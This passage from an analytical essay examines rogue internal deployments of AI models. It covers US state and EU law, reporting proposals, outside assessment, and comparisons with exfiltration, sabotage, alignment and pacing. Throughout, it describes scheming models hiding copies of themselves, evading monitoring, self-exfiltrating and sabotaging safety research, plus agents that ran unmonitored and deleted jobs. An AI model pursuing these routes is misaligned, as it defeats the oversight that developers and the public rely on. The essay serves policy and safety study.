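A company could still find a rogue internal deployment and have no duty to report it. Most of the incidents that SB 53 requires companies to report involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. That would cover a scheming model caught hiding a copy of itself. The law probably wouldn't require a report about the unmonitored agents that deleted jobs at Anthropic, since nobody was hurt and there is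 no evidence that the agents were deceiving the company.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has nearly the same text on internal use as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and renew it every two years. They have 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California, and both states allow only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

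California does more to protect employees who report problems. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for concerns and to send monthly updates to the person who raised one. These protections cover staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer with other duties who noticed a strange job on the cluster might not qualify. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent provisions in the RAISE Act.

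The fines are small for companies of this size. SB 53 allows California's attorney general to seek up to $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At $3 per accelerator-hour, $1 million would pay for less than two hours' use of 200,000 accelerators. A company would probably worry more about what a lawsuit might reveal than about the fine.

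### Does the EU AI Act apply?

Among general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act regulates those with "systemic risk" most strictly. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has this risk, which developers must assess and reduce. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. According to Delaney and colleagues, companies that sign the Code must tell the European AI Office how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and must guard against theft or sabotage by the models themselves. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

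These duties apply throughout a model's life, including development before release, so they cover at least some internal use of a model that its developer later sells in Europe. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a legal commentary, describes it as still an open question whether the Act covers a model that its developer never releases, and sets out both readings.

The case for coverage starts with the rule that the Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system into service in the EU, which includes supplying it "for own use". A general-purpose model on its own comes under the Act only when its developer places it on the market. But according to Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that open the Act, a model also counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. AI agents are systems built around a model,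 so on this reading a developer that gave its own agents to staff in its Paris office would bring the underlying model under the Act, even if it never sold the model. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading could exempt the most capable internal systems while covering less capable ones.

The best argument against coverage is also in Recital 97, which exempts a developer's own model when it is used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this exemption only in a footnote, but a company would surely rely on it. Regulators could reply that agents doing AI research are essential to the company's next product. This is convincing for an agent that improves the training of a model the company plans to sell, but less so for one that explores ideas that may never lead to a product.

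The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, by analogy with EU chemicals law, which treats small, controlled laboratory work differently from product development. On this reading, a model trained to misbehave for a safety experiment would be exempt, but an agent that made training more efficient would not. Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect, because some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous.

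Another exemption covers research and testing before a system goes into service. It would not apply to a company whose agents already do its everyday work, though it may be hard to say when testing ended and that work began.

Kwon and Casper think the Act would cover most general-purpose models in operational internal use, while Delaney and colleagues say only that the EU rules "arguably" address internal use. Kwon and Casper's broader reading seems better for agents that help staff in Europe build commercial AI, but it is weaker for a model used only in California, because it is unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union". The Act can also apply when people in the EU use a system's output, so a company that wanted to stay outside it might also have to keep the model's output away from its European offices.

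The table gives the main rules as enacted, with New York's later amendments.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties for internal use | Publish and follow a risk framework, summarise internal risk assessments, report critical incidents | As in California, plus a disclosure statement every two years | Assess and reduce systemic risk. Signatories of the Code also describe internal use and guard against insider threats |
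| Trigger | Model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | The same, with a link to New York | General-purpose model with systemic risk, placed on the EU market. Coverage of purely internal models is disputed |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Time to report incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on severity |
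| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

Only the EU's fines are large enough to matter financially to a leading developer. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. But the EU's rules are also the least certain to apply to purely internal use.

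### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper examined these laws in January 2026, along with a US federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps that could leave internal systems without oversight.

California and New York both require a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines the word. It could refer to the number of users, the length of use or how much the company relies on the results. A small team could give a new model wide permissions for a week and argue that this was not extensive use, although a week is easily long enough to start a rogue deployment. The federal bill has a larger gap. It prohibits companies from deploying a model without complying, but counts a model as deployed only when it leaves the developer's custody, so the prohibition does not cover internal use.

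The rules also assess systems at particular moments, even though internal systems change all the time. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it may be able to do much more, but if the company judged each change to be minor, none would have required a new disclosure. The EU's Code requires a new assessment when a model gains tools or computing power, but it too lets the company judge which changes are material. Fixed reporting dates are only a partial solution, because systems can improve a lot between reports at the current pace. If the length of tasks that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by almost 80% between two quarterly reports.

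Regulators still know only what companies tell them. The state laws require summaries rather than the underlying test results, and neither provides for independent checks. Kwon and Casper also describe a circular problem in which a regulator can't demand information from a company until it knows the law covers that company, and can't establish this without the information. This is not much of an obstacle with the leading developers, because everyone knows who they are. Regulators have a much harder time finding out which unreleased models those companies are running, and with what permissions. Regulators see more in other dangerous industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps inspectors at nuclear plants.

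Rogue deployments make this last gap worse because the company may not know about them either, so even an honest summary could leave them out. For this threat, regulators would learn more by asking how the company would find a rogue copy, and how often it has tested this, than by asking for a list of its internal systems.

Kwon and Casper describe several ways to narrow the gaps but endorse none of them. A law could apply to any system that does important work or can access sensitive infrastructure, whatever the company calls it. Alternatively, it could apply once a model has used a set amount of computing power in operation. That would be easier to verify, but total computing power is a poor measure of danger, since a few agents with wide permissions can do more harm than thousands without them. Companies could also keep continuous records of changes to their systems for regulators to inspect.

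### Proposals for internal oversight and reporting

Apollo Research's 2025 study of internal deployment, which Pistillo co-wrote, proposed that companies extend their safety policies to models used internally, including tests for scheming and measures to control it. Companies would also set rules on which staff and systems may use a model, and for what. A technical team would run the safeguards day to day, and a separate oversight board would make the most important decisions about internal use. The study also called for companies to share key information with governments and plan with them for emergencies.

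Of the proposals, the oversight board deals most directly with senior staff. It could make it harder for one executive to approve an unmonitored run, provided that its members didn't owe their jobs to that executive and the company's systems enforced its decisions. Without that enforcement, an administrator might be able to start the run without the board finding out.

Delaney and colleagues focus on what companies should report, and designed a single format to meet the legal requirements of California, New York and the EU. Under their proposal, a company would write a safety case, a structured argument that its internal use of a model is acceptably safe. The company would apply their test of means, motive and opportunity to both models and employees. It would also have to present the strongest arguments against its own conclusion.

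A company would update its safety case within 14 days if a more capable model, a model with fewer safeguards or a serious incident undermined it. Otherwise it would report every three months. It would give regulators the details of its defences against employees in a confidential annex, since a dishonest employee could use them to get around those defences.

Several items on their list bear on rogue deployments. A company would report whether its models can increase their own access, how much of their code enters production without human review, and what share of known misconduct its monitors catch. It would also report the results of tests in which a model tries to get past all the safeguards at once. Only the part about employees covers whether all interactions are logged. The part about misbehaving models should also cover the share of agents that a company monitors.

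The proposal's 14-day deadline would be better than waiting for the next quarterly summary, though a rogue deployment could do permanent damage within hours. Reports can show whether a company was prepared, but they can't replace the people and systems that have to respond. Delaney and colleagues accept that reporting is not enough without strong technical safeguards and regulators who can judge the reports.

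### Outside assessment on a company's terms

Outside assessors can examine evidence that a company won't publish, and they have less reason than the company does to interpret it favourably. Their questions can also lead a company to recheck its own records, as when Anthropic found its January break-in while collecting material for METR.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that assessors should focus on producing new evidence, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are mostly too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra wants assessors to publish as much of that evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, outside scientists could reach their own conclusions, and everyone could see which assessors were competent and which were too friendly to the companies.

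How much an assessor can publish depends on its agreement with the company. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the October 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues, and did neither. But if companies can block reviews, the public can't tell whether the published ones are typical.

The terms for METR's two November publications on Anthropic were better. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

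In its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders had to trust its judgment on points where they might have disagreed with it.

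Three weeks before these publications, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was beginning to get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. It has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

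A pledge constrains a company much less than a legal duty would. Under SB 53, a large developer must disclose how much it involved outside evaluators in assessing a model it releases, as DLA Piper notes, but it doesn't have to involve any. The companies with the weakest safeguards have the most reason to refuse outside evaluation, or to show evaluators only the work that looks good.

Even an assessor with an employee's access depends largely on the company's own records, and a rogue copy may not appear in them. Anthropic lists compute as too commercially sensitive to publish in full, so outsiders may never see the figures needed to check that every accelerator is accounted for. An assessor could get round both problems by secretly starting harmless unauthorised copies, with the permission of a few people at the company, and timing how long the security team takes to find them. The company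 could publish how many copies its staff found, and how quickly, without telling its rivals anything about how to train a better model.

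## How it compares with other routes to preventing catastrophe

Preventing rogue internal deployments takes staff, computing power and time that a company could use for other defences. Whether it should come first depends on how much of the total risk it removes and what the same effort would achieve elsewhere.

### A simple measure

A catastrophe could come about by several routes, such as a stolen model, sabotaged research or a hidden copy on the company's own machines. Let s be the share of the total risk that passes through one route, b the fraction of it that a defence blocks, and m the fraction of the blocked risk that moves to other routes. Then

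risk removed = s × b × (1 − m)

Suppose 30% of the total risk of catastrophe came through rogue internal deployments, and a company blocked 80% of that share. If none of the blocked risk moved elsewhere, the company would remove 24% of the total risk. If a third of it reappeared by another route, perhaps because a model that couldn't start a hidden copy sabotaged safety research instead, the company would remove only 16%. That would lower a 10% chance of catastrophe to 8.4%.

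These numbers are invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the real shares. In a reply to *The Case Against AI Control Research* (Wentworth, 2025), Shlegeris wrote that he had not justified a quantitative estimate in detail anywhere, partly because that would require forecasting things like whether escaped AIs would push developers into building superintelligence they couldn't control. Anthropic's August risk report considers eight routes but rates the overall risk only in words, and Mowshowitz doubts that any strict standard separates "very low" from "low" or "medium".

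The formula still helps locate disagreements. Someone who considers scheming models a minor problem thinks s is small, while someone who expects capable agents to get past any restriction thinks b is small. The value of m depends on who would have started the rogue deployment. A scheming model that finds one route closed will probably look for another, but a careless agent isn't trying to cause a catastrophe, so it has no reason to look for another route.

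The formula doesn't count the money or time a defence takes, so a defence that removes 16 points but delays all research by a year may be worse than one that removes 10 points and delays it by a month. The shares can also add up to more than 100%, because some catastrophes involve several routes. If a hidden copy would have to sabotage safety research to do serious harm, blocking either the copy or the sabotage would prevent that harm.

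### Greenblatt's ranking

In the essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt ranks priorities for control without using numbers:

1. Prevent or catch rogue internal deployments.
2. Get useful work from AIs that may be misaligned, without letting them sabotage it.
3. Prevent or catch other security failures, including self-exfiltration.

Rogue internal deployments rank first because the severe case would be so bad. Self-exfiltration ranks lower because a stolen copy would probably have much less compute and no privileged access.

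Useful work is second because Greenblatt hopes the danger will end with people using controlled AIs to help build a more capable successor they can trust, then handing safety work over to it. Sabotage could ruin this plan by leaving the successor misaligned or its safeguards weak. Greenblatt therefore prioritises safety research that people can easily check, then other checkable software work such as security improvements, then work like defence against biological weapons. Help with vague conceptual questions would be valuable, but Greenblatt doesn't think the plan requires it.

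Preventing AIs from manipulating people and preventing them from hiding their abilities in tests are lower on the list. Large-scale terrorism and hacking by monitored agents come last, even though they could be very harmful, because Greenblatt thinks they may be very easy to prevent. The order therefore reflects how much difference extra effort would make as well as how bad each outcome would be. The list covers only threats from misaligned AI, and doesn't compare control with alignment research, slower development or protection against human misuse.

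### How willingness to bear costs changes the order

Greenblatt assumes a developer that would be willing and able to pause for about six months to reduce the risk from misalignment. With a less or more willing developer, the order changes:

| What the developer would accept | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less than a six-month pause | Useful, unsabotaged work | Rogue internal deployments | Self-exfiltration and other security failures |
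| About a six-month pause | Rogue internal deployments | Useful, unsabotaged work | Self-exfiltration and other security failures |
| A pause of more than five years | Rogue internal deployments | Possibly self-exfiltration and other security failures | Useful, unsabotaged work |

A developer unwilling to do much about safety might be unable to prevent rogue internal deployments. A small team there could still get good safety research out of the developer's models, so Greenblatt would prioritize that research over prevention.

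A developer that is willing to stop development for a long time has more to lose from a stolen copy of its model. If the company planned to stop for five years, a copy running elsewhere could use that time to gain money, hardware and allies, and might force the company to resume. A company that would never stop for long loses less, because its own models and its rivals' would soon overtake the stolen one.

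Anthropic's recent decision to delay training its next model gives some idea of how willing one leading developer is to slow down. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had moved pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve weight security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that more than 100 technical employees are also moving from work on making models more capable to alignment and other projects. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and called it "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

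Six weeks is about a quarter of the pause Greenblatt assumes, but the difference in effect is much larger because Anthropic's other research continues. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's model suggests that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Stopping all research for six months would have 60 to 90 times that effect if it postponed those capabilities by six months.

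The forecast understates how much the delay could help against rogue deployments, though, because that depends on how much defensive work the company finishes before a more capable model starts working inside it. If 100 people spent the six weeks on that work, they would put in about 12 person-years. But Anthropic's existing models will keep running inside the company in the meantime, and some of the work concerns alignment rather than security. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have reached a natural gap between training runs. Another commenter thought an employee would speak out if the announcement were misleading.

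On this evidence, Anthropic will accept some delay but has not shown that it would accept anything like six months. By Greenblatt's reasoning, it is therefore unclear whether preventing rogue internal deployments should be its first or second priority. That depends on how much it can do without a long pause. Measures such as moving the weights to protected servers mostly take engineers' time, and Anthropic has already reassigned many engineers.

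### Preventing weight exfiltration

Preventing weight exfiltration removes a risk that would remain even if a company reliably prevented rogue internal deployments. A hostile government, a criminal group or the model itself could still steal the weights, and the company couldn't switch off the stolen copy.

An internal copy would start with much more compute than a stolen one. If eight accelerators can run 20 agents, an internal copy that secretly held 50,000 accelerators could run 125,000 agents. At $3 per accelerator-hour, a stolen copy with $1 million a month could rent about 460 accelerators, enough for roughly 1,150 agents. Renting 50,000 accelerators would cost about $108 million a month, which the stolen copy would have to earn, steal or get from an ally.

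An AI that escaped from its developer's systems would lose access to the developer's research and training runs unless it broke back in, and it would gradually fall behind as the developer and its rivals trained better models.

According to Greenblatt, a stolen copy could still be extremely dangerous. It could make a pause unworkable, ally with a government that had plenty of compute but could not steal the model, or do great damage if attack proved much easier than defence. Theft by an AI would matter less if many groups already had the same weights, because the escaped copy would have to compete with the others.

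Preventing exfiltration depends mainly on controlling what leaves the data centre. Shlegeris suspects that internal deployments are the bigger problem, mainly because he is optimistic about simple ways of controlling this. Mowshowitz is unconvinced that Anthropic could reliably stop its future models from escaping, and he rejects the company's suggestion that the harm would probably be contained if they escaped. If he is right, the two threats are closer in importance than Greenblatt's ranking suggests.

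Defences against rogue internal deployment and defences against the weights leaving the company support each other, and a company that built only one would move some of the risk to the other route. Hackers who can't get the weights out may run the model inside the company, and a model that can't run a hidden copy inside has more reason to copy itself out. Servers that never release the weights help against both, so a company should probably start with those. Other measures protect mainly against one. Compute accounting, for example, does little against a thief who copies the weights from storage.

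### Preventing sabotage of safety research

Preventing rogue deployments does not stop a monitored agent from sabotaging the work it has been given. Stopping sabotage depends on people being able to tell good work from bad. Companies can repeat experiments, give the same task to different models and concentrate on questions with checkable answers, but all of this gets harder as agents take on work that people don't understand. A commenter on Wentworth's essay noted that safety research may also be easier to sabotage than capabilities research, where clearer measures of success make poor work more obvious. If so, sabotage could let capabilities advance faster than safety even if a misaligned model was equally willing to sabotage both.

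A company could avoid the problem by refusing to use AIs for safety research, but then it would lose their help. Part of the value of Greenblatt's second priority therefore comes from research that reduces other risks. The formula for risk removed includes that value only if it counts those later reductions too.

Neither target can replace the other. A hidden copy with wide permissions could corrupt research without doing any of it, so a company that checked only its agents' work might trust results that the copy had changed. Agents that write security software could also leave gaps for a later rogue deployment to exploit. A company that can pursue only one target should consider how achievable each is. Blocking 80% of a route that carries 20% of the risk removes as much risk as blocking 40% of a route that carries 40%, if the blocked risk doesn't shift to other routes.

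### Making models aligned

If a model's goals reliably match what its developer intends, it won't start a harmful hidden copy of itself, steal its weights or sabotage its successor. Alignment could therefore block many routes to catastrophe at once, including ones nobody has thought of. It might also work for models too capable for any restriction to hold, while control probably won't.

People could still misuse an aligned model. An employee could run it without its safety measures for a bad purpose, and a hacker with access to the weights could retrain it. Alignment would help only if the model recognised the misuse and refused, and nobody had trained it not to refuse.

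Alignment also requires solving open scientific problems and knowing whether the solutions worked. Lifland writes that the AI Futures Project does not expect people to learn within a year or two how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with AIs speeding up the research. Companies already know how to encrypt weights and keep records of what their machines are running, so they can make progress on preventing rogue deployments without a scientific breakthrough.

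Alignment and measures to prevent rogue deployments each make failures of the other less dangerous. If a model had a 10% chance of attempting a harmful rogue deployment, and an attempt had a 20% chance of succeeding, the overall chance would be 2%. Halving either number would reduce it to 1%, and halving both would reduce it to 0.5%. But the better one defence becomes, the less the other adds. If alignment had already reduced the chance of an attempt to 0.1%, halving the chance of success would remove only a hundredth of a percentage point. So each can partly replace the other, though a company can't safely rely on this until it has good evidence that its models are aligned.

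The break-ins that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported last summer had both security and alignment causes. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Either a working barrier to the internet or a more careful model might have prevented the break-ins in Anthropic's tests.

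Control can also get in the way of alignment. Mowshowitz expects future models to know that the company is reading their reasoning, and thinks this could make them paranoid. One commenter on Wentworth's essay called it a potential moral horror to get work out of large numbers of misaligned AIs by surveillance. Someone replied that the techniques mainly frustrate an AI's wish to take over, and that companies could preserve its weights and compensate it later. An aligned model would work willingly, so the moral problem would be much smaller.

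### Slowing development

Slower development gives people more time to build every other defence. It could also reduce dangers that arise even when every model follows instructions, such as a country gaining a sudden military advantage or technology changing faster than governments can respond. It does little about the models companies already have, because an agent that can start a hidden copy today could still do so during a pause.

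AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability are developed, either in one country or internationally. A company can do only a limited amount of this alone, because its rivals may build the same thing a few months later. Most of the risk it prevents then moves to other companies. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, also describes the pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

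People disagree about how much slowing would be enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the right choices can make the risks very small, but that stopping or pausing is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Lifland's group thinks that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require international coordination. The group favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate a deal. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the group would favor resuming research as slowly as possible without falling behind.

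Amodei also proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day version. The estimates below come from the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland gives the estimates for automation, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives those for superintelligence.

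| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delays can be longer than the waiting period because the company has to wait again with each new model. But they don't reach years, because researchers keep using the best model already allowed, which is only slightly behind the newest one, as Gould and Bostock note.

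These figures may understate how much a waiting period could help against rogue internal deployments. It would keep the newest model out of much of the work that involves access to weights and training systems, and give staff time to test the model before it got that access. It would work best against this threat if the company also kept the model away from infrastructure work during the wait, which a rule about AI research might not require.

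A long pause, in turn, depends on preventing rogue deployments. If a hidden copy could keep doing AI research on a paused company's machines, development would continue without anybody's consent. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the US and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. It centres on verification because the parties don't trust each other. Inspectors would want records of what each large cluster was doing, and the same records would help a company find an unauthorised copy.

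Slowing development depends more on politics than the other routes do. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world, and that societies have made efforts on the necessary scale before. It is more optimistic about domestic regulation than about international restraint, but fairly pessimistic about both. A company can start protecting its weights without waiting for these political changes.

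### Preventing misuse by outsiders

Preventing every rogue deployment would not stop someone from using a released model to plan a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon, because the model would be running where its developer intended, perhaps with its monitoring switched on. Developers would still need other defences, such as training the model to refuse, filtering dangerous requests and checking who their customers are.

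Anthropic's biological filter was off for 11 months. The Next Web reported that the lapse covered 133 million contractor chats, and considered it more serious than anything else in the August risk report. The lapse did not involve unauthorised copies. Anthropic had approved these uses of the model, so knowing where every copy was running would not have revealed the problem.

Misuse is also more easily displaced than rogue internal deployment. A person who can't get help from one company's model may try another company's, or download an open-weight one. A company might therefore block 90% of the dangerous requests it receives but remove much less than 90% of the danger. A rogue internal deployment requires access to one particular company's machines, which the AI can't replace as easily.

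Defences against rogue internal deployment and defences against misuse overlap when outsiders break in. Hackers who start a copy of the model inside the company can run it without filters, so restricting access to the weights protects against some of the worst misuse. Otherwise the two defences are largely separate, and neither can replace the other. Greenblatt's ranking can't be used to decide how to divide effort between them, because it leaves out misuse by people who are not conspiring with an AI.

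### Wentworth's case against control research

John Wentworth argues that control research concentrates on the wrong failures. In his essay, companies first build AI of roughly human ability that can greatly speed up research, and later build superintelligence. He expects superintelligence to kill or permanently disempower people unless somebody has already solved some hard technical problems. Control researchers hope the early AIs will help solve those problems.

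Wentworth thinks the early AIs are much more likely to fail at this than to plot against anyone. In his central story, a company asks them how to align a superintelligence, and they produce "slop", which looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Nobody can test the answer without building the superintelligence. The company's researchers, whose experience is with weaker models, believe they have a solution, and the company goes ahead.

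No agent in this story lies, hides or runs without monitoring. In one variation, the AI flatters the researchers by finding clever arguments for ideas they already liked. In another, someone tests whether the AI is scheming and correctly concludes that it isn't, but the test doesn't show whether the AI's solution works. Wentworth considers 2% to 20% a sensible range for the chance that early AIs scheme successfully, but believes most of the danger lies elsewhere. His view implies that s, the share of total risk from rogue internal deployments, is small. If that share were 5%, blocking 80% of these deployments would remove at most four percentage points of the total risk.

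His description of control covers only models that deceive people intentionally, but rogue internal deployments can also come from hackers, dishonest employees and careless agents. Their share of the risk is therefore somewhat larger than his description implies. This only partly answers his argument, because the careless deployments found so far have done limited damage.

Shlegeris called the essay a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but not a convincing reason to give control less than about 20% of all safety research effort. He thought it robustly good to stop early AIs from escaping or massively sabotaging research, and he counted getting useful research out of scheming AIs as part of control. He also thought control might reduce risk from moderately superintelligent models. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that the two had identified their disagreement but not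 debated it. Wentworth expected early scheming to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, while Shlegeris expected the opposite.

Another answer is Greenblatt's plan, in which the early AIs would help build a successor just capable enough to replace human safety researchers and trustworthy enough to be left to continue the work. This is easier than aligning a superintelligence but still vulnerable to slop, because people would have to judge whether the successor was trustworthy and might accept a bad argument that it was.

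One commenter put numbers on Wentworth's two stages, assuming a 10% risk of disaster in the first and 99% in the second. The chance of getting through both would be 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. The commenter supposed that $1 billion for control would halve the early risk to 5%, raising the chance to 0.95%, while $1 billion for alignment would cut the later risk to 98%, raising it to 1.8%. The commenter concluded that both were worth paying for, but the alignment money raises the chance by 18 times as much, so alignment is the better choice for anyone who can afford only one. Preventing early disasters is worth more when the later risk is lower. If the later risk were also 10% and the same money halved it, the two would be equally valuable.

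Other commenters worried that controlled AIs would speed up work on superintelligence as much as work on safety, so the safety work would be no more likely to finish in time. Someone replied that this objection applies to almost any plan that doesn't include a pause. Another commenter thought that preventing small disasters might remove the warnings that would make people cautious. But control could also produce warnings, because a company that catches a model trying to start a hidden copy can show others the evidence.

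Wentworth's argument is much stronger as advice to researchers choosing a field than as advice to a company deciding whether to secure its machines. Most of the people who would encrypt weights or improve a scheduler would not otherwise be working out how to align a superintelligence, so preventing rogue deployments could justify their effort even if it addresses only a fairly small share of the risk. But his argument is a good reason not to treat success at preventing them as permission to build more capable models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises Amodei for the related belief that excellent operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards far from adequate for superintelligence.

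### Losing influence without a rogue deployment

People could also lose their influence gradually even if every copy of every model runs where it should, so preventing rogue deployments would not reduce this risk. A company might let agents choose its experiments because they choose well, and later let them set its budget. Governments might rely on AI advice until few officials could judge it. Each step would be authorised and might look sensible, but eventually people might be unable to change course. Mowshowitz argues that AI could do unbounded harm without having dangerous goals and without anything in particular going wrong.

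Greenblatt considers subtle influence by monitored AIs less urgent than rogue deployments or sabotage. That is fair for misaligned AIs that try to manipulate people, because a company can train and test models against the more obvious forms of manipulation. It doesn't apply to the worry that people will willingly hand over their decisions to well-behaved AIs.

Gradual change leaves time to respond, provided that people keep the means to do so. A company that knows where all its models are running and can still stop them has more options than one that has lost track of them. But if hospitals, power grids and ministries all depended on the same AI agents, shutting them down might be too disruptive, even if their owners knew exactly which machines to turn off.
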